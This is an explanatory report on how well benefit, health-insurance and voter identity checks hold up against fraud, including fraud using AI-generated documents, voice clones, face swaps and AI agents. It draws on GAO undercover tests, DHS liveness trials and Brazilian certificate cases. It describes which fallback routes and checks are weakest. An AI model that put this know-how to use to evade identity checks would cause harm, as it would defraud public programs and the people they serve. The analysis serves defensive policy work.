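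An office could estimate the share of new applications that are false fairly cheaply by picking 400 at random and checking each one thoroughly, including those that passed its screening. If 5 percent of all new applications were false, it should find about 20, give or take eight or nine. That would be precise enough to distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 20 percent, as long as the checks didn't rely on documents the applicants supplied.

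## Do personal data and uploaded documents still prove anything?

Agencies have long accepted correct personal details and documents as evidence of identity. Thieves could already supply the details in 2020, before AI agents could have helped them.

### The pandemic wave

When someone files an ordinary American unemployment claim, the state looks up the wages employers have reported and asks the last employer why the job ended, so some of the evidence comes from people other than the claimant. In 2020 Congress extended benefits to self-employed and gig workers, who often had no wage records and no employer to ask, so states relied heavily on self-attestation. A claim made with a stolen name and Social Security number could look just like a real one.

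GAO later estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent, was lost to fraud. The estimate covers fraud of every kind, so it doesn't show how much went to thieves using stolen identities and how much to real people who lied about their work.

Some agencies also gave applicants a short quiz based on their credit report, with questions such as which of four streets they once lived on or which bank gave them a car loan. Only the real person was supposed to know the answers, but a thief who buys a stolen credit file gets them too. According to Biometric Update's *Fraud rings exploit federal weaknesses as Washington falls behind*, agencies relied on these questions during the pandemic, and fraudsters with breached or purchased data easily got past them. The article draws on a report by Socure, which sells an alternative,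 but GAO has given agencies a similar warning.

Credit-history questions are a decent test of whether someone exists in the credit bureaus' files, but a poor test of whether the applicant is that person. A thief with detailed data on the victim passes. A real person with no credit history fails, and an invented person usually does too, because there is no credit report to draw questions from.

Methods that worked spread quickly. Maimon's team counted Telegram posts about unemployment fraud, including boasts about successful claims, advertisements for application services and tutorials. The count rose from about 340 in the week of August 13, 2020, to more than 12,000 in the week of October 14, though some sellers may have posted the same advertisement many times. The rise is better evidence that *c*, the cost of an attempt, was falling than of how much fraud took place, because the count includes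 posts rather than claims. Newcomers could buy or copy a method instead of working out a state's weaknesses themselves.

Emergency business loans relied on self-attestation too. Maimon says offenders learned to form companies quickly and produce false business records, and can now use those skills on ordinary loans backed by the Small Business Administration. Since May 2026 his team has seen social media posts offering help with invented revenue, payroll records and financial statements. Some sellers prepare the whole application and take a percentage of the loan. One fraudster's advertisement showed a purported $74,500 loan offer as proof of success, but Maimon does not say how many of these loans lenders have approved.

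### Twenty invented applicants

The federal health insurance marketplace, HealthCare.gov, is a good test of what happens after an applicant fails a check. People with modest incomes can use it to get subsidized private insurance. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators invented 20 people and tried to insure them. They followed instructions as an ordinary customer would, and made counterfeit documents with publicly available equipment and software.

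Four of the 20 applied in October 2024 for coverage through December.

| Applicant | Route | Identity check | Other proof the marketplace requested | What GAO sent for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HealthCare.gov | Failed the credit-history questions, then passed with fictitious documents | Income, citizenship | Nothing |
| 2 | HealthCare.gov | Failed the credit-history questions, then passed with fictitious documents | None | Nothing |
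| 3 | Broker listed on HealthCare.gov | No request for documents | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Fictitious proof of citizenship, which the marketplace accepted |
| 4 | Broker found through an advertisement | No request for documents | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Nothing |

All four got fully subsidized coverage, at a combined cost of about $2,350 a month.

The two online applicants failed the credit-history questions, as GAO expected. The marketplace then let them submit identity documents instead and cleared them based on fictitious documents.

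The two who used insurance brokers gave Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. That same month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the marketplace, had begun requiring a verifiable number on applications submitted through brokers' systems. The systems flagged both numbers as unverified. Each broker then phoned the marketplace's call center, got the applicant's permission to continue the call alone, and submitted the application. The brokers may have thought they were helping a customer with a paperwork problem.

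The marketplace sent a notice saying it had verified the fourth applicant's income from documents GAO had submitted. GAO hadn't submitted any, so even a perfect forgery detector would not have helped.

The four had also applied so late in the year that every deadline for the requested documents fell after the 2024 coverage had ended. SNAP's postponed checks put only the first month or two of benefits at risk, but these false applicants could collect everything they had applied for before the documents were due.

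GAO then sought coverage for all 20 in 2025, and the marketplace approved 19. GAO dropped the other application when the broker stopped responding, so it's hard to credit any check with stopping it. The marketplace later cancelled one person's coverage because GAO hadn't sent the requested proof of citizenship, though a determined forger would presumably have sent a fake. The other 18 were still covered in September 2025, at a combined cost of over $10,000 a month.

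GAO warns that these results can't be generalized to everyone enrolled. *Trump admin puts Obamacare Marketplace agents on notice for possible violations* (Cirrone and Mizell, 2026) reports a CMS claim that 35 percent of marketplace enrolments may be illegitimate, which an undercover test can't confirm or refute. The test does give a rough estimate of *p*, the chance that a false application gets through. If fraudsters applied much as GAO did, 18 successes in 20 would be consistent with a true rate from about 68 to 99 percent. More results should follow, since GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), published in July, still describes the investigative work as ongoing.

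The online cases show why a weak fallback route can cancel out a strong main check. Suppose a share *q* of false applicants pass the main check, and everyone who fails can upload documents, which reviewers accept from a share *d* of false applicants. Then

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*

If the credit-history questions stop 95 percent of false applicants but reviewers accept 80 percent of the forged documents from the rest who failed, 81 percent get through overall. Making the questions so hard that only 1 percent of false applicants pass would reduce this to about 80 percent. Keeping the same questions and training reviewers until they accept only 10 percent of forgeries would reduce it to 14.5 percent. These figures are illustrative, but an agency that has spent years improving its main check could easily still have a weak document review.

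Even without AI, the marketplace couldn't just remove the fallback, because real people without credit files would then fail for the same reason as GAO's invented applicants.

A fraud ring might still find the marketplace less attractive than these pass rates suggest. The subsidy goes to an insurer, so someone who invents an enrollee gets health coverage in a false name, which is hard to turn into cash. Brokers have a more direct incentive because insurers pay them for enrolments.

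### One number on 125 policies

GAO also searched the marketplace's data for Social Security numbers with more than a year of subsidized coverage in a single year. It found over 29,000 in 2023. The most heavily used number had over 26,000 days of coverage, or more than 71 years, across more than 125 policies. For 2024, GAO first reported nearly 66,000 overused numbers, then nearly 68,000 a week later in testimony with the same title, GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025). Overused numbers made up only 0.21 percent of all numbers with subsidized coverage in 2023 and 0.37 percent in 2024 by the earlier count, and some of the overuse may come from typing errors.

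CMS deliberately accepts a Social Security number that is already in use, because otherwise a thief who enrolled first would lock out the number's real owner. CMS officials told GAO that they remove duplicates monthly, and that a name that doesn't match Social Security records should prompt a request for documents. GAO's findings suggest that CMS doesn't always request them. When it does, the false applicant gets another chance to upload documents.

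Over 58,000 numbers in the 2023 data also matched death records. In more than 19,000 of these cases, the name and date of birth didn't match, which could mean that somebody had built a synthetic identity around a dead person's number. It could also be a mistake, since the death file sometimes lists living people.

Brokers were probably behind much of the misuse. GAO found at least 160,000 applications for 2024 with likely unauthorized changes, up from at least 30,000 for 2023. It counted only applications that three or more brokers or insurance agents had acted on for the same start date, so it would have missed many simpler cases. Confirmed complaints about unauthorized enrolments and plan switches rose from 66,548 in 2023 to more than 300,000 in 2025, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *New Watchdog Report Confirms Significant Structural Failures Enabling Widespread Obamacare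 Fraud* (2026), a release from its Republican leadership.

A simple change to broker logins was one of the better fixes. CMS noticed that some broker accounts were submitting over 800 enrolments a day, which suggested that several people were sharing a login. In March 2024 it began making brokers log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days. It also had the websites they used check that each user matched the marketplace login. CMS officials told GAO that the number of sessions then fell sharply. The changes made high-volume use of one account harder and asked nothing more of applicants, though the drop in sessions doesn't prove that fraud fell.

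CMS had less success confirming that customers had agreed to a change. Since July 2024, a broker taking over a customer's enrolment has generally needed a three-way call with the customer and the call center. Staff check three pieces of personal information, but groups GAO interviewed said these may include public details such as a name and date of birth, so the call has the same weakness as the credit-history questions. A broker may also be able to avoid the call by submitting a new application. Some state marketplaces use one-time passcodes, which at least show that somebody with access to the customer's phone or email approved the change.

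On August 31, 2026, CMS removed over 760,000 people from plans it considered unauthorized. It later reinstated a small number whose coverage it should not have cancelled, according to insurance industry sources cited in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026). In October, insurers were contacting the people behind another 419,000 sign-ups and had to tell CMS who didn't respond. Some policy experts worry that real customers lost coverage because they missed a letter or a call. Failing to reply is weak evidence that a person is fake, and it will get weaker if fraud rings use AI agents to answer insurers.

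### What generated documents add

Generative AI matters mainly because it makes each attempt cheaper, and because it could get forgeries past reviewers who now catch crude fakes.

Maimon told Congress that realistic forged documents and photographs used to be expensive and technically difficult to obtain, but criminals now sell them as a service. In the tax refund schemes his team follows, thieves start with a stolen identity and generate a driver's license if a bank or tax service asks for more proof. They may also make a video of the face, which is a problem for selfie checks. Requiring a document used to add a meaningful cost to using each stolen identity, because each victim needed a separate forgery. When software can produce the forgery, that cost may be close to zero.

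AI agents could also weaken the common defense of asking for several documents and checking them for contradictions. A careless forger might list one address for an employer on the pay stub and another on the job letter. An agent working from a single set of invented facts should make fewer of these mistakes, though Propel's tests suggest that agents still make many others.

It's harder to say how often reviewers accept generated documents. Maimon shows examples but gives no acceptance rate. In GAO's four applications for 2024, reviewers accepted counterfeit identity documents from two people and counterfeit proof of citizenship from another. This is a little evidence about counterfeits in general, but three successes are too few to estimate a rate. A reviewer who caught 60 percent of forgeries would still miss three in a row about 6 percent of the time. We also can't be sure that anyone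 examined these documents closely, given the notice about income documents that nobody had sent.

An agency could measure this by mixing known forgeries and known genuine documents into its reviewers' ordinary work. It would need both kinds because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every forgery. The genuine documents should include creased papers and bad phone photos, or the test would overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

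### Brazil's medical certificates

Brazil relies on uploaded documents for a large benefit, temporary disability. Workers insured by INSS, the national social security institute, can claim it through a system called Atestmed by uploading a medical certificate instead of being examined by a government doctor. According to Ministério da Previdência Social's *Atestmed passo a passo*, the certificate must show the patient's full name, the date, the estimated rest period, details of the illness, and the professional's signature and registration stamp.

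A forger can copy every item on that list, while a busy doctor may leave one out. INSS received over 1.6 million requests through Atestmed in 2023 and rejected 46 percent for not complying with its rules, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024). Some of the rejected requests presumably included forged certificates, but a forgery made to fit the rules would have been more likely to comply than a real certificate that omitted the rest period. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well INSS detected fraud.

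In January 2024 INSS introduced software to check the doctor's name, signature and registration number, as well as where the file came from. This should catch invented doctors, but certificates that use a real doctor's details are harder to catch. *Máfia da falta ao trabalho* (Proscholdt, 2026) reports a false certificate that used a cardiologist's name. If a forger pairs a real doctor's name with the right registration number, the two will match, just as a stolen name and Social Security number do.

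Forged certificates are also cheap. Proscholdt found advertisements starting at R$29 (a few dollars), and *Atestados médicos falsos são vendidos por R$ 40 no WhatsApp* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) also reports sales on WhatsApp and Telegram. The certificates Proscholdt found were for time off work rather than disability benefit, but the arithmetic is similar. If a false claim would bring in R$2,900, a R$29 certificate pays for itself at a success rate of 1 percent. The main deterrent is probably the risk of getting caught, since these claimants apply in their own names.

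Neither price shows whether AI produced the certificates. Schmitz and colleagues recorded the attempts with AI-generated certificates and say the government responded with better AI detection, but they don't give a count or an error rate. At this scale, even an accurate detector could flag many genuine certificates. If nearly all of 1.6 million certificates were genuine and the detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of them, about 32,000 people a year would have to defend real papers while too sick to work.

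The pensions ministry says Atestmed approves claims at about the same rate as in-person examinations. Perillier (2026) gives the approval rate as 60 to 65 percent. This is mildly reassuring, because we might expect the document route to approve more claims if many forged certificates were getting through. But people who choose Atestmed may have different illnesses from those who are examined, and the two routes could have similar approval rates despite quite different mistakes. The ministry also temporarily restricted access to the new version of Atestmed for 167 of its 3,560 examiners after finding signs that they were improperly refusing claims.

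An audit, *Relatório de avaliação dos procedimentos adotados pelo INSS*, recommends considering a change to the 2023 rules to define what examiners should do when a document shows signs of fraud. Without such a definition, better detection might achieve little, since examiners need to know what to do with a certificate after software flags it.

ANMP, the association of federal medical examiners, wants to end Atestmed and make in-person examinations the rule again. Its members carry out those examinations, so it has an interest in the outcome. In a letter to the president of the lower house, ANMP (2025) cited an INSS backlog of 2,626,779 in August 2025 as proof that the system had failed. According to O Popular's *Fila da perícia do INSS pode crescer acima do previsto*, the ministry and INSS had warned that restricting Atestmed would lengthen the queue, which they expected to reach 3.6 million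 by the end of 2025.

That restriction was part of a budget measure in June 2025, which cut the longest benefit available through Atestmed from 180 days to 30. For a claimant who would have taken the maximum, this reduces *B*, the payment, by five-sixths, even if nobody can spot a forgery. But honest people with long illnesses then need an examination, and the government raised the limit to 90 days by July 2026. *INSS amplia prazo de auxílio-doença sem perícia; veja o que muda* (Coimbra, 2026) reports that in September the government extended the document-only rule for another 365 days. Keeping a check that forgers can beat may be reasonable if the alternative is making millions of sick people wait, as long as each false claim can take only a limited amount.

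### Images and issuer records

An applicant can alter a pay stub before uploading it, but to change a state agency's wage record they would have to mislead the employer or the agency, or break into a database. A better image generator doesn't help with any of those. Digital credentials signed by the issuer are based on the same reasoning.

A record still proves only what its issuer knew.

| What the office wants to know | Uploaded image | Record from the issuer | What the record can miss |
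|---|---|---|---|
| Who is applying | Photo of a license | Licensing agency's file | A thief using the real holder's details |
| Income | Pay stub | Wage or tax record | Cash earnings, or a job lost last week |
| Inability to work | Medical certificate | Confirmation from the doctor | A doctor who sells certificates |
| A firm's payroll | Payroll spreadsheet | Payroll tax filings | False filings by a real company |

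Doctors who sell medical certificates are a concern in Brazil. Jornal de Brasília reports that the federal medical council considers it an ethical violation to issue a certificate without a consultation or medical assessment. If a doctor did that, checking with the issuer would confirm that the certificate was authentic, even though nobody had examined the patient.

The health insurance marketplace already had access to issuer records when GAO tested it. Its automated system compares applications with sources such as Social Security and tax data, and asks for documents when it can't verify something. It asked three of the four applicants in late 2024 for further proof, so the matching worked at least partly. But the marketplace then accepted a fictitious document from one of them as proof of citizenship, which let evidence the applicant controlled settle a doubt that the record check had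 raised.

Offices allow this because records are sometimes wrong about honest people, and refusing everyone whose application didn't match would turn away eligible people. Last year's tax return won't show that somebody lost their job in March. GAO notes that when CMS tried to use prison records to find applicants who were in custody, it got so many false positives that it went back to accepting the applicant's word.

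A better way to resolve a mismatch is to ask another independent source, as SNAP offices can when they contact an employer or landlord. But the office needs to find the contact details itself, because an AI agent with a synthetic voice could answer calls to a number the applicant supplied.

Uploaded documents are still useful for finding out whom to ask, since a pay stub names an employer and a certificate names a doctor. A forged document may also help prosecutors if the person who sent it applied under their own name. But if the office never checks with anyone else, an upload gives it little more assurance than self-attestation would, and honest applicants still have to find, photograph and send the document.

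## Do selfies, calls and interviews still show that a person is present?

An office that no longer trusts uploads can ask the applicant to do something live, such as solving a puzzle, speaking on the phone, turning their head for a camera or coming to a counter. Each check is meant to show that a person is present, and some are also meant to show that it is the right person. Getting past them takes an attacker anywhere from almost no effort to several hours of somebody's time, and the checks that demand the least have held up worst.

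### CAPTCHA puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a test on a web form, such as picking out every picture with a bicycle in it. It relies on people recognizing images better than software does. It is designed only to separate people from machines, so someone who solves it could still be using a stolen identity.

Software has been able to solve CAPTCHAs for some time. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues reported near-perfect results against Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used of these tests, though they had trained part of their system on about 14,000 labeled images. In 2025 Teoh and colleagues used a general-purpose commercial model that solved 60.7 percent of puzzles across 26 types, at a cost of $0.024 per try, or about four cents per success. In *Robot Visions* (2026), Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free models on an ordinary laptop to pass 92.6 percent of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. The models had solved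 only about half of the individual puzzles in earlier tests, so the higher figure presumably reflects second and third tries.

reCAPTCHA now tends to judge visitors by their browsing history and behavior, and it shows puzzles to those it can't place. Sivakorn and Gottlieb therefore used fresh browsers with no history. What they beat was a fallback route, and it has the same flaw as the health insurance marketplace's document uploads, because the most doubtful visitors get a check that is easy to fake.

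Harder puzzles help somewhat. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best model solved 90 percent on a clean page and 62 percent of the harder versions. When the test also checked how the models clicked and dragged, the best score was 45 percent, and the previous leader fell from 88 percent to 24 percent on the same kinds of puzzle.

A 45 percent pass rate would still be enough for a fraud ring if the website allowed retries. If each try were independent, a machine would pass within four tries 91 percent of the time. Stronger models have also come out since that test. A year earlier, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) used a different set of puzzles and found that every agent scored well below people's 93.3 percent.

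Even a perfect CAPTCHA would be a poor fit for a benefit office, because it would block a parent who has an AI agent fill in her SNAP form but let through a thief who types in a stolen name by hand.

### Matching a voice to a recording

Some agencies let returning callers identify themselves by voice. Software compares the caller's speech with a sample recorded earlier, called a voiceprint. The check relies on nobody else sounding quite the same, so a good enough copy of the caller's voice defeats it.

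In 2023 a Guardian Australia reporter got into their own account at Centrelink, Australia's benefits service, using their customer reference number and an AI clone of their voice. The newspaper didn't reveal how many attempts this took, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. The system's supplier, Nuance, claimed 86 to 99 percent accuracy in detecting synthetic voices. If the lower figure applied to clones like this one, about one in seven would go undetected. In YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*, Hank Jongen of Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, called the system "highly secure" and said that callers face additional tests in unusual circumstances.

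Centrelink still uses voiceprints to verify callers. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated on November 9, 2026, says that a voiceprint can replace a customer's PIN and security questions and that the system can detect impostors and recordings, but it gives no error rates. It also says the voiceprint will work if the customer has a cold or their voice has changed. A system that tolerant may also accept an imperfect voice clone. The tax office has a similar system for phone calls and its app, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*.

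Unlike attacking a CAPTCHA, attacking a voiceprint requires a recording of a particular victim. Nadine Lavan, who led a study of cloned voices, says in Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices* that making the clones took a few minutes of recordings, minimal expertise and almost no money. But an attacker has to find those recordings for each victim, and many people on benefits have never put their voices online. A former partner with old voice messages and access to the mail may be a more realistic attacker than a ring with 10,000 stolen identities.

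Voice matching also does little to verify new applicants. Centrelink registers a voice only after the customer has supplied a PIN or identity documents, so the voiceprint is no more reliable than that first check.

### Selfies and liveness checks

In a remote identity check, software usually examines a picture of the applicant's license, compares the face on it with a selfie, and runs a liveness check on the selfie. The liveness check can be passive, where the software only analyzes the image or video, or active, where it prompts the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

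In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a printed photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video straight to the checking software. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions of injection attack, one that plays images or video made in advance and one that swaps a face in real time. Software that checks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may miss injected video, because no mask or screen was used.

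The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the best independent tests of presentation attacks, using volunteers and unnamed commercial products. In the earlier round, testers made more than 1,200 attacks on 21 liveness products. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four products stopped every attack, while one missed 88 percent of the printed photos and screens. The median product missed 2 percent of those simple attacks. Active products accepted between 41 and 94 percent of real users. They wrongly rejected 20 percent of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9 percent of younger adults.

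In the newer round, held in 2025, the department tested 18 liveness products. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of the six active products met its limit for missed attacks, but only one of the 12 passive products did.

The same program tested seven products that check licenses. Six of them accepted too many forgeries, rejected too many genuine licenses, or did both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The table gives some results from the 2025 round.

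| Product | False attempts accepted | Genuine attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The passive liveness product that met the limit | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active liveness product from IDEMIA | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Another active liveness product | 0% | About 6% |
| License checker with the fewest false rejections | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| License checker that rejected almost everything | Over 10% | Over 97% |

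The product in the last row accepted more than 10 percent of forgeries but less than 3 percent of real licenses.

Weak license checks undermine good liveness checks. If a thief puts his own photo on somebody else's license, his selfie will match it, so only the license check can catch him on a single application. But he has to show his own face every time, so an agency that compared selfies across applications could notice the same man applying under 50 names. A ring that generated a different face for each identity would avoid being caught this way.

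The DHS results also depend on how people take their selfies. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive products on 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1 percent of real users. In office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine kept false rejections below 3 percent on every phone. Only four did so when people took their own selfies with an automatic app, and only one did in very dim light. One product rejected almost nobody in office lighting but 66 percent of people in dim light on one model of phone.

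None of these figures applies to injected video. The DHS attacks ranged from printed photos to masks and specialized hardware, according to Facephi, a vendor that took part, and testers presented all of them to a camera. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of injection. Six volunteers performed a random series of actions in each of 36 honest sessions and 72 attacks. In the attacks, software swapped another face onto the volunteer's and bypassed the camera. The system accepted two attacks (2.8 percent) and rejected four honest sessions (11.1 percent). With so few sessions, the true rate of accepted attacks could easily be close to 10 percent, and the true rate of false rejections anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the same six people took part throughout.

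The random actions helped the detector. While the volunteers held still, it gave a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest session 88 percent of the time. This rose to 99 percent when it averaged its scores over all the actions. However, one type of action made detection worse against one of the two face-swapping tools, so an agency would have to keep retesting the actions as the tools change. Attacks also took about a second longer to complete an action, but a rule based on this delay would penalize people who are slow to respond.

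In the tax refund schemes that Maimon follows, thieves use generated faces and video to try to get past checks at tax preparation services and at the banks where they open accounts to receive the refunds. This is evidence about private companies' checks, even though the government loses the money. Maimon gives no success rate, so it's unclear whether these videos usually work or whether fraudsters are advertising a few successes. He also says fraudsters are discussing using deepfakes to get past the newer checks on federal student aid.

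According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), European rules for identity proofing now require independent testing against injected video. An agency buying a liveness check should also want to see those results, because a product could do very well in the DHS trials and still accept video that never came from a camera.

### Interviews by phone

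A phone interview, such as the one many SNAP applicants have, can confirm that a person is there and let the interviewer test the applicant's account.

A voice on the phone is now very weak evidence of a person. PYMNTS's *Scientists Say AI Voices Now Match Humans* reports that listeners in a study led by Lavan judged cloned voices to be real 58 percent of the time and real voices to be real 62 percent of the time. At those rates, a listener's judgment that a voice is real raises the odds of it being real by only about 7 percent. The listeners heard recorded samples, and a conversation should give them more clues. But ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes an Australian radio host who took a sales call from an AI "real estate assistant" and needed several minutes to realize it was an AI.

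The best evidence on cost comes from research on phone scams. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* found that listeners rated some AI callers about as highly as human ones. It also estimated that scam calls made by people lose money at US wages, while calls made by several AI models would be profitable. The saving on wages should carry over to benefit interviews, but the success rates don't, because the AI was trying to persuade ordinary people rather than a trained caseworker.

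The ring in the earlier example spends $4 on each attempt and gets $1,000 from 1 percent of them. If the office adds a 30-minute interview that catches nobody, and the ring pays someone $20 an hour to answer the questions, each attempt costs $14 and loses $4 on average. If an agent can take the call for 50 cents, the ring makes $5.50 per attempt on average. The office would still spend 5,000 hours of caseworkers' time on interviews for 10,000 false attempts. A fixed number of appointments limits how many false claims the office can pay, but false applicants then take slots from people who need food.

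Interviewers may be able to spot some agents for now. Language Log's *“Voice AI” is really Text AI with a voice overlay* describes research in which live voice systems responded to a caller's words but not the tone. One ended an emergency call because the crying caller insisted that everything was fine. The systems could mostly recognize distress or sarcasm when researchers asked them to, so this weakness may not last. Caseworkers who listened for odd reactions would also suspect people who are nervous or speak little English.

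The value of questioning applicants about their story is harder to judge because it depends on what the interviewer asks. A scripted interview mostly repeats the questions on the form. A person who has forgotten what they wrote may answer wrongly, but an agent can have the whole application in front of it. A fraud ring that has been through a few interviews also knows the script. Unexpected follow-up questions may not help much either, since a language model can easily invent a plausible supervisor or bus route.

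An agent has more trouble when the interviewer can compare its answers with information the applicant didn't supply. If the state's wage records show a second employer that isn't on the form, a real applicant can usually explain when that job ended and why. An agent can invent an explanation, but the caseworker can check it with the employer. The interview is useful here because it produces claims that somebody can check, and a fluent answer proves very little if nobody does.

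Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI agent in a real benefits interview, so it's hard to say how often one would pass. Interviews are still useful for honest applicants, because a caseworker who asks about rent or work hours can correct mistakes an agent made on the form before they cause trouble.

### Interviews by video

On a video call, a caseworker can see the applicant's face and ask for something unexpected, such as standing up or moving a lamp. An attacker can respond with a live face swap. In the tests by Firc and colleagues, a real person sat behind every swapped face and performed the actions. This attack still needs someone to attend every interview, so the ring in the example would again be paying $20 an hour. However, the swap lets one person appear as hundreds of different applicants without a caseworker recognizing them.

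A ring would save the wages too if it combined a generated face with a conversational agent. Maimon lists talking avatars among the tools that criminals can now get easily, but he gives no example of one getting through a live interview with an official. Firc and colleagues cite the best-known success, a widely reported case in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The case shows that a person on a live call can be fooled, but $25 million justifies far more preparation than a $1,000 benefit payment does. The worker also thought he was taking instructions from his boss, whereas a caseworker has to decide whether to believe a stranger.

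For now, a live video interview with unpredictable requests probably costs an attacker a good deal more to fake than a phone call. This advantage will last only while generated video can be detected or needs a human operator, and neither seems safe to assume for long.

### Appearing in person

Appearing at a counter requires a human body, which software can't supply. Partly for this reason, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has urged the US standards agency to move away from remote face recognition. It favors face or fingerprint checks that stay on a person's own device, and "robust in-person or live-help alternatives." In-person help looks safer than live help by phone or video, which has the weaknesses described above.

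A fraud ring can still pay people to go to a benefit office in person. Counts of these paid stand-ins are hard to find, and the closest evidence concerns money mules, who move stolen money through bank accounts for a fee. Maimon describes online markets where rings recruit them. Rings that can recruit people to put their names on bank accounts can presumably also recruit some to visit a benefit office with a forged license.

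Using stand-ins for office visits is difficult at scale. Burris's large ring made 35,894 applications in a month. If each had required an office visit, and a stand-in could manage five visits a day, the ring would have needed about 240 people working every day. An agent could book the appointments and brief the stand-ins, but it couldn't shorten the trips. Each stand-in also risks arrest on the spot and might give evidence against whoever hired them.

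A fraud ring spends less on stand-ins if it can reuse them. Someone who visits 50 offices under 50 names is hard to catch if each office only glances at a license. If the offices take a photo and compare it with earlier ones, the ring needs new people much sooner. Software is fairly good at this comparison, though resemblance makes it harder. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median product in the DHS trials was about 11 times more likely to confuse two people with similar demographics than two people picked at random. If the rate for random pairs were one in 10,000, it would be about one in 900 for similar ones. A stand-in who resembles the victim would usually still fail to match a genuine photo, so the ring would need a forged license with the stand-in's own picture. Staff would need to be able to spot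 the forgery.

An office visit also does not stop a real claimant from submitting a false pay stub, because they can hand it over at the counter as easily as upload it.

A physical requirement is a real obstacle only if the attacker has to meet it again for each claim. Maimon visited the listed address of a Florida medical equipment supplier after people in several states reported charges for equipment they had never requested. The office was closed, and the leasing manager confirmed that the company had left abruptly. In a case still in court, the Department of Justice alleges that this supplier and another company submitted at least $3.76 billion in claims to Medicare, Medicaid and other insurers. If the allegations are true, a real office did little to limit the fraud, because the rent was the same however many claims the company sent.

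## Do proofs of residence and voter-list rules hold?

Most offices check residence from a bill or a database entry with the address on it, and never see the home. That makes residence easier to fake than it should be, given that an AI agent can't live in a home.

### Bills, records and front doors

| Proof of residence | What it rests on | Can an agent supply it alone? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
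| Utility bill, lease or bank statement | An image | Yes | A forgery that satisfies the reviewer |
| Address on a driver's license record | A record | Only by using the details of someone who has one | A holder who has moved, or a thief using the holder's details |
| Code posted to the address | A place | No, somebody has to receive the mail | A rented mailbox |
| Home visit | A place | No, somebody has to answer the door | A person who is there only for the visit |

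A record may have the same weakness as an image of a document. If the licensing agency took the address from a utility bill, its record is no better evidence of residence than the bill was.

A code sent by mail is a stronger check because a thief with 10,000 stolen identities can't collect mail at 10,000 victims' homes. The thief could get around this by claiming a recent move, so that the code goes to an address the thief controls. An office can limit this by also sending a notice to the old address.

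It's cheap to control an address. Commercial mailbox businesses accept mail for their customers, often at an ordinary street address, and virtual offices let a company list an address where none of its staff work. Maimon visits both to check addresses linked to suspected fraud, and he says fraud networks spent some of their pandemic proceeds on virtual mailboxes. He doesn't say how many of the addresses were empty. His one detailed example is the closed office of the Florida medical equipment supplier, where a mail carrier could have delivered a letter without learning that the company had gone.

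Suppose a mailbox costs $20 a month. It adds $20 to *c*, the cost of an attempt, if a ring uses it for one claim, but only 20 cents if the ring uses it for 100. Counting claims per address would catch the ring that files 100, but it would also flag shelters, dormitories and large apartment buildings, where 100 honest people may well apply.

Refusing mailboxes altogether would be worse for honest applicants. Georgia voters who had registered at P.O. boxes told ProPublica and election officials why they needed them. Some were homeless, two were engineers who traveled from project to project, and one was a survivor of domestic violence hiding her home address.

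A home visit avoids most of these problems, but it takes a lot of staff time. A $100 visit would be hard to justify for a $300 benefit but easy for a $30,000 disaster grant. It is unclear how often false residence claims succeed in benefits, disaster aid or resident tuition, and Maimon's visits don't provide a rate.

### From registration to a counted vote

Election offices also check where voters live, mostly from records. The Help America Vote Act of 2002, in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, generally requires each state to keep a single computerized voter list and give every registered voter a unique number. Applicants must supply a driver's license number or, if they have no license, the last four digits of their Social Security number. The state assigns an identifying number to applicants who have neither. It compares the details applicants supply with its licensing records,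 but someone using stolen details would pass this check, as with other name-and-number matching.

People who registered by mail and have never voted in a federal election in the state must also show photo identification or a copy of a current utility bill, bank statement, paycheck or government document with their name and address. They can send the copy with the registration form or the mail ballot, or bring it to the polls. The law exempts anyone whose number, name and date of birth already match a state record, so the copied bill is a fallback for people whom the record check couldn't confirm. GAO's invented applicants got into the health insurance marketplace by uploading documents through a similar fallback, and a generated bill could well pass here too.

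The law requires more checking for people who have no document at all. They can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they decide whether each voter is eligible.

Some states accept similar papers at the polls. According to the Institute for Responsive Government (2026), Alaska accepts a utility bill or a hunting license, and its officials can waive identification for a voter they know. Arizona accepts two non-photo documents instead of a photo ID. In these states, a forged bill helps an attacker only if someone takes it to the polling station, and one person can't easily do that 500 times in a day.

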